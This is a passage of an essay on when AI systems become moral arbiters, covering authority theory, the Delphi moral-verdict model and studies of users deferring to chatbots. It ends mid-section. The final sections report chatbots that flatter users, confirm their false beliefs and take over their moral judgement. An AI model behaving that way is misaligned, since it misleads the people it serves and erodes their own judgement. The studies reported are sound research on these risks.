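# Should AI systems judge moral and political questions, and when does a tool become an arbiter?

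## Advice, verdicts and authority

An AI system judges a moral or political question when its output favours one answer, for example that a driver was at fault, a law is unjust or a project deserves public money. Most of the systems people now use this way are language models, which are programs trained on text that produce text in reply to a request. Some people ask them such questions privately, and some courts and government offices do so in their work. People have disputed whether machines should have any part in such judgements since at least the 1970s. That dispute draws on a much older one about when a person who knows better should also get to decide.

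A verdict answers a question by saying which side is right, who is responsible or what should be done, rather than only giving relevant information. An aid is a system whose output a person weighs while forming their own judgement. An arbiter gives a verdict that settles the question for others, either because a rule makes it binding or because people let it replace their own judgement.

Suppose a driver turns left across a junction and an oncoming van hits her. The van was doing 65 km/h where the limit was 50, and a garage had fitted its brake pads badly the week before. Deciding who is responsible involves deciding who caused the crash, who is to blame for it and who must pay, and these can be different people.

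Cause is mostly a matter of fact. An engineer with the skid marks and the van's data recorder could try to work out whether the crash would have happened at 50 km/h, and that question has an answer even if nobody finds it. The turn, the speed and the brakes probably all had to go wrong together. Choosing one of them as "the" cause involves a judgment about what people on the road are entitled to expect of each other, which is why nobody names the council that built the junction as the cause.

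Blame also requires a moral standard for how much care a driver owes to strangers and what excuses her. If the woman turning left had the first seizure of her life at the wheel, she caused the crash, but few people would blame her. Liability, the duty to compensate for the loss, follows legal rules and can differ from both causation and blame. In many countries, a delivery firm must pay for harm its driver causes on the job, even if no manager did anything wrong. When a court splits the loss 70 to 30 between the van and the car, it can use the speed as evidence, but the split is its judgment of how bad one failing was compared with the other.

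A system that estimates a van's speed in a crash gives information, but one that outputs "the van driver was 70% at fault" gives a verdict. The percentage looks like a measurement, but it depends on a moral standard that the output doesn't state.

### The engineer and the judge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical (or epistemic) authorities, whose judgements are reasons for belief, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action. An engineer who explains a crash is a theoretical authority, and a judge who orders someone to pay is a practical one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a study of law-making and generative AI, relies on the same distinction.

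Once someone shows that the engineer misread the skid marks, her report no longer gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. A judge's mistaken ruling, by contrast, normally still binds the parties until a higher court overturns it. Philosophers call this kind of reason to obey "content-independent" because it comes from who issued the directive and how, regardless of what the directive requires.

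Some philosophers reject the division between practical and theoretical authority because they find the idea of practical authority incoherent. They treat the state as, at best, a theoretical authority on what duties people already have. Linda Zagzebski instead defends an authority over belief that parallels authority over action. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014) examines her thesis. The dispute matters for AI because, if all authority rested on knowing best, a reliable enough system would have as much authority as any court.

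Authority also has a merely descriptive sense. A government has de facto authority when people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. A chatbot could acquire something similar without any statute if enough people stopped arguing once they had its answer. A system may also influence a decision before it gives an answer. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that systems help define what a decision is about, as when an agency comes to treat a family's need as a predicted cost, or an applicant's merit as a score. The official who then signs the decision has formal control over a question that someone else framed.

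### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how practical authority could be legitimate, using an arbitrator as his model. *Raz and Argument from Authority Part One* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates it with two neighbours who quarrel over loud music in the evening. One already has reasons for playing the music, and the other has reasons for wanting quiet. The arbitrator weighs those reasons, perhaps with some that neither had thought of, and rules. The neighbours then act on the ruling without reconsidering whether quiet matters more than music, because settling that was the arbitrator's job and weighing the same reasons alongside the ruling would count them twice.

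Raz generalised this into the service conception of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as several linked theses. The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the normal justification thesis, one party normally has legitimate authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the pre-emption thesis, an accepted directive is a reason to act, and it comes with a second-order reason not to act on the considerations it replaces.

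An authority's instruction pre-empts only some of a person's reasons. A manager's instruction displaces an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. An authority is also legitimate only for people who would do better by following it, and only on the subjects where they would. A retired crash investigator may have no reason to accept an AI system's finding about a collision, though her neighbour would be wise to accept it.

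Raz added a restriction, the independence condition, for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but he should still choose them himself. The central question in the debate over moral deference (accepting a moral view because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons) is whether deciding for oneself is also more important than deciding well on moral questions. The debate is older than Delphi, a system built to state what is right and wrong, but applies directly to it.

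### The accuracy argument in numbers

The case for deferring to a better judge is at bottom arithmetic. Suppose that on some class of yes-or-no questions a person is right 70% of the time and a system 85%, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other. Four outcomes are possible:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 0.595 | 0.105 |
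| Person wrong | 0.255 | 0.045 |

The person and the system disagree in 0.255 + 0.105 = 0.36 of cases. The system is right in 0.255 / 0.36, or about 71%, of those. When they agree, adopting the system's answer changes nothing, so a person who always adopts it is right 85% of the time, compared with 70% on her own.

If she has nothing further to go on, treating the system's answer as one input among others can only mean overriding it now and then. If she sides with herself in a random half of their disagreements, her accuracy is 0.595 + 0.18, or 77.5%. Every override therefore lowers her accuracy on average, which is a simple example of pre-emption.

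Critics of Raz say that ignoring the facts of a particular case cannot be rational, and that deciding when to make an exception requires the same deliberation the rule was meant to spare us. Raz's answer was to make exceptions only in clear cases. This can improve accuracy slightly. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time on a fifth of the questions and knows which fifth it is, while the system is right 85% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. If she trusts herself on that fifth and the system on the rest, she is right 87% of the time, two points more than if she always followed the system. That gain disappears if she is overconfident about which cases are clear.

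All this assumes that there is a correct answer. The question of the van's speed plainly has one, but people disagree about whether the question of the driver's share of the blame does. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that certainty about what morality requires would justify imposing it, but that where we do not know the moral truth, or whether there is one, nobody can appeal to it to legitimise power over others, so a political justification is needed instead. Still, it is fairly easy to accept that some moral truths exist, since anyone who thinks that sex discrimination is unjust has already accepted one.

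Scoring moral verdicts is the harder problem. In *Authority and Expertise*, the political philosopher Daniel Viehoff (2016) uses the example of a shoemaker. People who cannot make shoes can still tell whether shoes fit, so they can judge a shoemaker's record. But marking someone's past moral judgements takes the same ability as answering the moral questions oneself. An accuracy score for moral verdicts therefore depends on the moral views of whoever did the marking, and a score of 85% against a panel of people measures agreement with that panel.

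Sometimes even a factual prediction can't be checked. Seth Lazar gives an example in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). An algorithm predicts that a defendant would probably be rearrested if released, so the judge keeps him in jail. Nobody can then observe what he would have done if freed.

Whether the system's errors are independent of her own matters less to a lone user than one might expect. If she and the system are both wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4.5%, and each is as accurate overall as before, the system is right in 86% of their disagreements. That is a larger share than with independent errors, so she has more reason to defer when they disagree. Agreement is less reassuring, however, because an answer that both give is right 85% of the time, compared with 93% when their errors are independent.

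The effect is much larger for a group. If eleven people, each right 70% of the time and erring independently, decide by majority vote, the majority is right about 92% of the time, more often than the system. If each of them instead defers to the same system, which is sensible by the reasoning above, all eleven cast the same vote and the group is right only 85% of the time. Real people share many mistakes already, so 92% overstates how accurate a real group would be. Still, advice that makes every member of a jury or a parliament more accurate can make the body as a whole less accurate.

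### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that even a system that passes on every count would have no claim to rule. He defines authority as the moral power to require others to act, and he calls inferring that power from knowing best the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent.

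Estlund allows that some people know better than others what should be done politically, but he argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many views that are mistaken. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Accuracy still matters on his account. Estlund's model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to get things right. A coin toss would have no such authority. A procedure has authority when it is accurate enough and people can accept it, so a more accurate procedure may lack authority.

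The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argued that "because I know best", when true, is a better answer to the boss question than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that the acceptability test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. His suspicion has some force, since the test's result depends heavily on who decides which views are disqualified.

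A defender of Raz can reply differently to Estlund's complaint that a premise linking expertise to authority is missing, because the normal justification thesis is such a premise. Viehoff explains that we have reason to take permissible means to doing what morality requires of us, and that one such means is to follow someone whose judgement on the matter is more reliable than our own. An expert's directives can therefore bind us because they help us do what morality requires. In Viehoff's example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board who cannot perform the resuscitation himself directs another passenger to do it. That passenger ought to do as the doctor says because the doctor says it, even though no one voted to give the doctor authority.

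The doctor, though, needs no expertise in ethics, because the duty to save a life already exists and he supplies only the means. But a law sets out what people must do all things considered, and getting that right takes moral judgement. In the crash, a system that is reliable about braking distances is in the doctor's position, while one that apportions blame needs expertise in ethics.

Stephen Darwall raises a further worry about Raz's test with the case of a financial adviser. Her client would do better by following her instructions, but she has no standing to demand that he obey, and he does not answer to her if he ignores them. Raz could reply that her recommendations apply only if he wants the money, or that how he arranges his life is for him to decide. Raz also denied that a duty to follow a directive requires the authority to have a right to be obeyed. That denial saves the thesis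 as an explanation of why someone may have a duty to do as a reliable adviser directs, but the thesis then explains little about who may compel him.

Viehoff ultimately rejects rule by experts, and he does so on the service argument's own terms. If an expert's authority exists to make up for my unreliable judgment, it does so only when I can identify the expert more reliably than I can judge the question myself. Suppose two systems always contradict each other, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 15%. A person who is right 70% of the time unaided gains by consulting them only if she chooses the better one more than 79% of the time. If the worse system were right half the time, the threshold would be 57%. With moral questions, she has to choose by comparing each system's past verdicts with her own considered views, which means relying on the same weak judgment that led her to seek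 help.

Political authority also has to cover most of a community, so its members must converge on the same expert. A conservative Catholic and a secular liberal who each examine the record carefully will tend to settle on different systems. They might converge if they stopped examining the record and followed whatever system came with their phones, but then their choice wouldn't depend on how reliable the system was. I think the Razian reply answers the bare charge of fallacy but leaves Estlund's political conclusion largely intact.

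Both arguments leave open one route to power for an expert system. Viehoff separates the claim that people should obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority rests on other grounds. Legislatures rely on the second claim when they delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do, within limits and subject to review. An office-holder's power then comes from the law that created the office. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes this kind of delegation as a model for AI, and courts have begun to test it in cases where a chatbot helped to write the decision. Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), adds that power must be in the right hands as well as serve the right purposes, and he doubts that the few employees of private companies who design the algorithms that shape so much of common life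 are the right people to hold it.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

The arguments so far leave open the possibility that a good enough machine, properly appointed, might judge. Joseph Weizenbaum thought that machines should not be given some tasks, however well they performed them. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach "correct" ones, but he concluded that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in *Judging Computation*).

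Weizenbaum's reasons also apply to computers more capable than those of his day. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgement and draws on things that calculation leaves out. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being. He also said that he did not believe people need expert guidance on moral questions, from machines or from anyone else.

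McCarthy had already raised the strongest objection when he asked what is wrong with letting a machine do a worthwhile task if it would do it well. He was asking about psychotherapy that actually cured people. The question is more pressing in court, where refusing the better judge harms people. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Lazar's point about unobservable outcomes makes such results hard to establish, but if they hold, a man who spends months in jail because a tired judge misread his file can reasonably ask what he gained from having a human judge.

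Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He believed that therapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that the picture of humanity it spread would do the culture more harm than the cures did good. He offered no evidence for this prediction. His own illustration also weakens his argument. The people he describes as coming to see patients as things "to be cut and sewed" are human surgeons, so having a human make the decisions does not guarantee humane treatment.

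His position is more defensible if it is limited to blame. Blaming the van driver partly means holding something against him, and being someone he could answer, apologise to or be forgiven by. A program can print "the van driver is to blame", and the sentence may well be true, but it is unclear whether anybody has then blamed him. This argument doesn't apply to estimating the van's speed, and it applies little to deciding who pays for the repairs, because the injured driver mostly needs the right sum soon.

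## Delphi, a system built to state what is right and wrong

Delphi is a program that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict on it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a public demonstration online in October 2021. It answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that visitors sent Delphi more than four million queries. Visitors could accept or ignore its verdicts, but it gave them no facts or arguments to weigh.

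### 1.7 million judgements

The researchers followed the political philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements on particular cases and look for patterns in them, rather than writing moral rules for Delphi themselves. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this choice in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version. First, programs handle general rules badly when the rules conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt the people you love" do when someone considers a white lie. Second, researchers put more of their own values into the system when they pick the rules than when they collect other people's answers.

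The Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's collection of moral judgements, holds 1.7 million entries from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Another 144,000 come from short stories in which a character acts well or badly, 28,000 from social media posts that people had labelled for prejudice, and 21,000 from scenarios with a clear-cut answer. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) traced the situations to their origin. Many began as posts on Reddit, especially on a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The judgements came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Where the workers' demographics were recorded, most were white Americans.

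The researchers used templates to turn this material into questions and answers. For example, the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others became a statement with the answer "yes, it is kind", and its reversal ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") got the answer "no, it is kind". This produced 478,000 yes/no items. The other 1.2 million or so items are free-form. Each has a description of an act, a label of good, bad or discretionary (up to the person), and a phrase such as "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". An early version of the demonstration also ranked two actions against each other.

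Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters. The Delphi team took a version already trained further on common-sense questions and trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. They chose this version because moral verdicts often depend on common sense. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

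### What the 92.8% measured

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples kept out of its training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. The journal version adds GPT-4, from 2023, which scored 79.5%. These scores are now out of date, and the comparison favoured Delphi even at the time, because Delphi had trained on 1.7 million examples in the same style as the test. GPT-4 was given none, though thirty had raised GPT-3's score by more than twenty points.

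The headline figure of 92.8% also measured whether answers were plausible, which is a looser standard than whether they were right. Three crowdworkers rated the plausibility of each answer to a sample of 1,000 test questions, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 91.2% on free-form descriptions and 94.3% on yes/no statements, which average to about 92.8%. A rater can find more than one answer plausible. Someone who thinks it's fine to let a friend's call ring out might still accept "it's rude" as a reasonable thing to say. The raters also came from the same marketplace as the people who had supplied the training data.

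In a second test, Jiang and colleagues added circumstances to simple acts, creating 259 situations, to see whether Delphi's verdicts changed accordingly. Delphi scored 88.7%, while GPT-3 scored 72.6% with thirty examples and 75.4% with three. The researchers found that when a new circumstance made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but by a matching amount only 74.5% of the time.

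Most people would make many of these shifts. In Delphi's answers, killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong. Mowing the lawn late at night is rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Ignoring a call from your boss during working hours is wrong, but it's okay if you're in a meeting.

Other shifts are hard to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's verdicts on parents who buy Christmas presents for their children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and the answer became "wasteful" only at $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. The team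 admitted that it had trouble with unlawful acts too. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Visitors soon found phrasings that drew out racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the institute added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards made visitors tick three boxes of terms before they could ask anything.

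The researchers measured one effect of wording. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in about 6% of those concerning wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The example about property can be read as a description of how the world treats poor people or as a claim about what they are owed, and adding "should" removes the first reading. Delphi's critics think the whole project depends on the same ambiguity.

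### Opinion and prescription

Talat and colleagues considered the best that such a model could achieve. The training data are pairs of a situation *s* and a judgement *j* that somebody made about it. Training makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the model by minimising the sum of −log *p*(*j*|*s*) over all the pairs. A model that succeeded perfectly would give each judgement the probability that a random member of the surveyed population would make it. If 60 of 100 workers would call it okay to miss a cousin's wedding for a work trip and 40 would call it wrong, the perfect model would assign "okay" a probability of 0.6, which is a potentially useful survey result.

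Delphi showed its visitors a single phrase, such as "It's okay", which leaves out the forty workers who disagreed and no longer describes the workers' opinions. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgement inherently ranks some ways of acting above others, so a system that generates one is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intended. They call such models unsafe at any accuracy because matching the crowd's judgements more closely would not change this.

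They also object to averaging as a way of doing ethics. People work out moral views by arguing, and often by dissenting from what most people around them accept. A Delphi trained on majority opinion in 1850 would probably have labelled denying women the vote acceptable, and its scores would have treated dissenting judgments as noise.

Majorities can even contradict themselves. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of how researchers test the moral competence of language models, cites this known result from the theory of collective choice. Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother her car, and three workers all agree that this was wrong only if she had promised to lend it and the promise still held.

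| | Did she promise? | Did the promise still hold? | Was refusing wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker B | Yes | No | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most workers say she made a binding promise, most say she broke it, and most say she did nothing wrong. A model that learned the majority answer to each question would learn all three.

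Talat and colleagues also make narrower criticisms. Some of the judgements are not moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", but that is a health matter. The descriptions are a few words long, and nobody can say in advance which missing details would change a verdict. Someone who relied on a harmful verdict would have nobody to hold to account, because a program cannot take responsibility for it.

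Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral judgements rather than prescribing them. In the journal version of their paper, they say that it predicts the judgements of American participants and "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. They add that they publish the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents, and that it is for theorists and society to debate whether a successor should ever advise people directly. Their wording is more careful here than in the preprint, where they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the journal version, they write instead that its predictions match the labels crowdworkers gave.

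Delphi's developers also accept that crowds have prejudices, and they point out that Rawls later changed his own method to let principles of justice correct collected opinion. They tried two corrections of this kind. For Delphi+, workers reviewed about 78,000 queries from the public site, many of them about race or gender, and the team retrained the model on the corrected answers. The rate of denied rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid splits a description such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, paraphrases it in several ways, and collects Delphi's verdict on each part and paraphrase. It adds verdicts from moral rules such as "do not kill", marks every pair that conflicts, and computes the final answer that leaves the least conflict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hostile questions from the public site but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

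The reply succeeds against the critics' broadest claim, that providing a moral judgement is prescriptive regardless of context. A historian who writes that respectable Victorians thought it improper to dine alone prescribes nothing. But the site printed "it's rude", not "most of our American participants would call this rude", which would have been a description like the historian's. The corrections are another problem for the reply. In the human rights test, the researchers counted every denial of a right as an error, whatever the crowd might think. That is a good moral standard, but a model that its makers have adjusted to meet it no longer simply reports opinion. To avoid prescribing, the team would have to leave the crowd's prejudices in.

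### Hills and Sliwa on taking someone's word

A far better Delphi might give verdicts that were nearly always right. On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, a person who simply accepted them would still lack moral understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, set out her argument and build on it. A pupil can know that stealing from a friend is wrong because a teacher told her, but to understand why, she has to connect the act with the reasons against it herself. Without that understanding, she has little to guide her when a friend forgets about a loan and she is tempted to keep quiet. She also can't justify herself to the friend, except by saying who told her.

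Robert Howell (2014), writing about an imagined service called "Google Morals", also argued against deference, on the grounds that virtues need practice, like an instrument or a language, and someone who always takes advice never practises. Iskra Fileva (2023) focuses more on the community. She argues that its members find out what is right partly by checking one another, and that people who only defer leave this work to everyone else.

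Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues, against critics of deference, that taking someone's word on a moral question is no worse in itself than taking it on any other question, and that sensible people do it all the time. A man dividing his late mother's belongings with his sister may know that he tends to favour himself. If he asks a fair-minded friend what split would be just and does as she says, he seems more conscientious than if he had trusted his own judgement. When deference looks bad, it is usually for some other reason. The person may be asking about something any decent adult should know, or the question may be so disputed that he has no good way to choose an adviser.

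Hills's objection applies fully to Delphi, because a verdict like "it's wrong" gives the user nothing to understand. A friend who says "that would be unfair to your sister" has at least begun to give a reason. Current chatbots give reasons at length, and a user who follows the argument and finds it sound has gained understanding by Hills's standard. Landes and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the speaker doesn't understand what it is saying, since the user relies on the argument and her own grasp of it. But she is then no longer deferring to the chatbot. If she ignores the argument and just follows the recommendation, the reasons have made no difference.

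Sliwa's defence applies less well to Delphi. It requires an adviser who is reliable and whom the person has grounds to trust, and Delphi's scores show only that crowdworkers found most of its answers plausible. Delphi did best on easy questions, which a competent adult has no need to ask. In the inheritance case, a machine has one advantage, which is that it has no stake in the furniture. But its verdict depends on the brother's own description, and he will probably leave out the piano his sister paid for, so the bias he hoped to escape by asking can still affect the answer. A friend who knows the family would ask about the piano.

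Hills's argument is also limited, whether the adviser is a machine or a person. It shows that the brother is worse off as a moral agent if he defers, but the sister cares mostly about getting her half. Landes and colleagues say they are assessing whether advice improves the person who takes it, and that for this purpose consequences matter less than motives. When a decision mainly affects someone else, that person may reasonably care more about the consequences.

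### One dinner, three advisers

Some philosophers have tried to design artificial moral advisers that would avoid these problems. Landes and colleagues use the example of choosing between a steak and a vegan pizza. Suppose a woman faces this choice at her father's seventieth birthday dinner. He picked the steakhouse because he loves it, and he will be hurt if she makes a point of refusing the meat. She thinks rearing animals for food is wrong, but she is also very fond of steak.

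In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that works from the user's own values. She would choose a framework of values in advance, within limits that moral experts had programmed to prevent vicious advice. The adviser would also monitor her for anything that might distort her judgement, and might warn her that she is hungry and on her second glass of wine. It would recommend the pizza if she had ranked animal welfare above family harmony, and the steak if she had ranked them the other way round. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing that ranking, which she did weeks ago when she set the adviser up. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that she need not understand how her values lead to the recommendation, so her moral skills may not improve much.

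Their own proposal, from 2020, is a Socratic assistant that never recommends anything. It would ask her why she thinks eating the steak is wrong, whether that is her best reason, and whether she has any evidence that one order makes a difference to a farm. It could supply facts, point out that she ate her mother's roast at Christmas without complaint, and describe what other people have done in her position, but it would leave the choice of what to order to her.

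Landes and colleagues propose a standard for judging designs rather than a separate third machine, and they think the Socratic assistant meets it best. An "authority machine" gives advice for the user to take at face value, while an "inspiration machine" gives her something to think about, which can be a statement as well as a question. The machine might say that she should have the steak because she will enjoy it most. She may then notice that pleasure has little to do with her hesitation, and that she is worried about the look on her father's face. But the statement helps only if she treats it as something to argue with. If she just orders the steak, the machine has worked as an authority machine.

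The distinction therefore depends on the user as much as on the machine, so designers control only part of it. A question can also imply a verdict. Landes and colleagues give the example "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which few people would mistake for an open inquiry. The value-based adviser at least makes its starting point visible, whereas a user may not notice which considerations a Socratic assistant never raises.

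None of this is based on trials of actual advisers. Landes and colleagues argue partly by analogy with satellite navigation, citing a 2020 study which found that habitual use harms people's spatial memory. They also cite research on professional Go players, who improved after studying how AI programs play, but this supports their case less well. Go programs mostly show the move they rank highest, and the players learned by working out why. This suggests that a verdict without an explanation can teach someone who already has the skill to examine it, though a beginner who copied the moves might well learn nothing.

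### Testing more than the verdict

An adviser of any of these kinds would have to notice what matters in a situation and reason about it. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed published papers, without running any models themselves, to find out whether existing tests measure those abilities. Between March and July 2025 they searched for papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models, then followed citations to and from those papers until they found no more. They classified the resulting 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, by the cases each used, the behaviour it examined and how it scored the results.

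All but one of the papers tested verdicts. Three-quarters of them (52) scored the verdicts against some reference answer, such as the majority view of crowdworkers, as the Delphi team had done. The other abilities got much less attention:

| What the papers tested | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Whether the model gives reasons for its verdict | 33 |
| Whether its verdicts are consistent across similar cases | 28 |
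| Whether its reasoning is any good | 27 |
| Whether it weighs the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Whether users can steer it towards different moral outlooks | 13 |
| Whether its verdicts fall within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Whether it can tell that it needs more information | 3 |

The survey gives some support to a favorable view of machine verdicts. In seven of its papers, human judges compared moral answers from people and from models, and in several of these they rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. But these ratings only assess the answers. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually produced its verdict, so a judge might be admiring an argument that played no part in the decision.

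Snoswell and colleagues think most moral questions should not be scored against a correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would instead hold a model to the standards people in a divided society expect of each other: its verdicts should stay within the range of reasonable views, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. These standards give up on a single right answer but still rule out approving of genocide. As with Estlund's "qualified" points of view, much depends on who sets the limits, and the field has little to offer on that question. The survey counts ten papers that tested whether verdicts were reasonable, but elsewhere calls the question "still untouched".

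Snoswell and colleagues' most serious complaint is that the cases given to models had usually been simplified in advance. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered in it. In the rest, someone had already reduced the situation to a few sentences in which nearly every detail was morally relevant. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking it on the last 1%. People who bring their own troubles to a machine have to choose the details themselves, and they are seldom neutral about what to leave out. One of the three papers on missing information dealt with this problem directly by introducing ClarifyDelphi, a system that responds to a description like those Delphi received by asking a question about it.

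## Asking a chatbot who is in the wrong

People now ask general-purpose chatbots about their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. A woman can describe last night's row with her boyfriend, ask which of them was in the wrong, and get an answer within seconds. She doesn't have to accept it, so the chatbot becomes an arbiter only if she lets its verdict replace her own judgement.

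In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often users come close to doing that. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, were at Anthropic. This gave them data that outside researchers rarely get, but outsiders can't check the results against the conversations, and the company had an interest in the findings. They published their rating instructions, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own chatbot.

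### A scale for handing over moral judgement

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that are not true to their own values, or act against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead him into thinking that the land is scrub, press him into ranking economic needs above the environment though he values the environment more, or draft a public comment for him that doesn't express his position.

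A transcript seldom reveals what somebody's values are, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential for these effects. For value judgements, they rated how far the user was handing moral questions over to Claude:

| Level | What happens in the conversation | Example of what a user writes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | |
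| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgements, and Claude becomes the "arbiter of right/wrong" | "tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

Someone can regularly ask for verdicts and still weigh each one, so the moderate level probably includes some people who used Claude as an aid. At the severe level, what users wrote suggests that they had stopped weighing the verdicts they received.

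Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, first discarded conversations that were irrelevant to the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could see common patterns without exposing anyone's conversation.

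The researchers compared the models' work with human ratings. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also noticed that summaries did not always match the transcripts, and warn against reading the rates as precise.

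### Rare overall, common in talk about relationships

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of people handing over value judgements were rarer, but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest imagining a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At these rates, between 10,000 and 76,000 of them would involve a person systematically handing over moral judgement.

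About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which accounted for some 40% of all use. The 8% includes not only users who let Claude decide right and wrong, but also users whose beliefs Claude wrongly confirmed and users who had Claude write their messages to a date.

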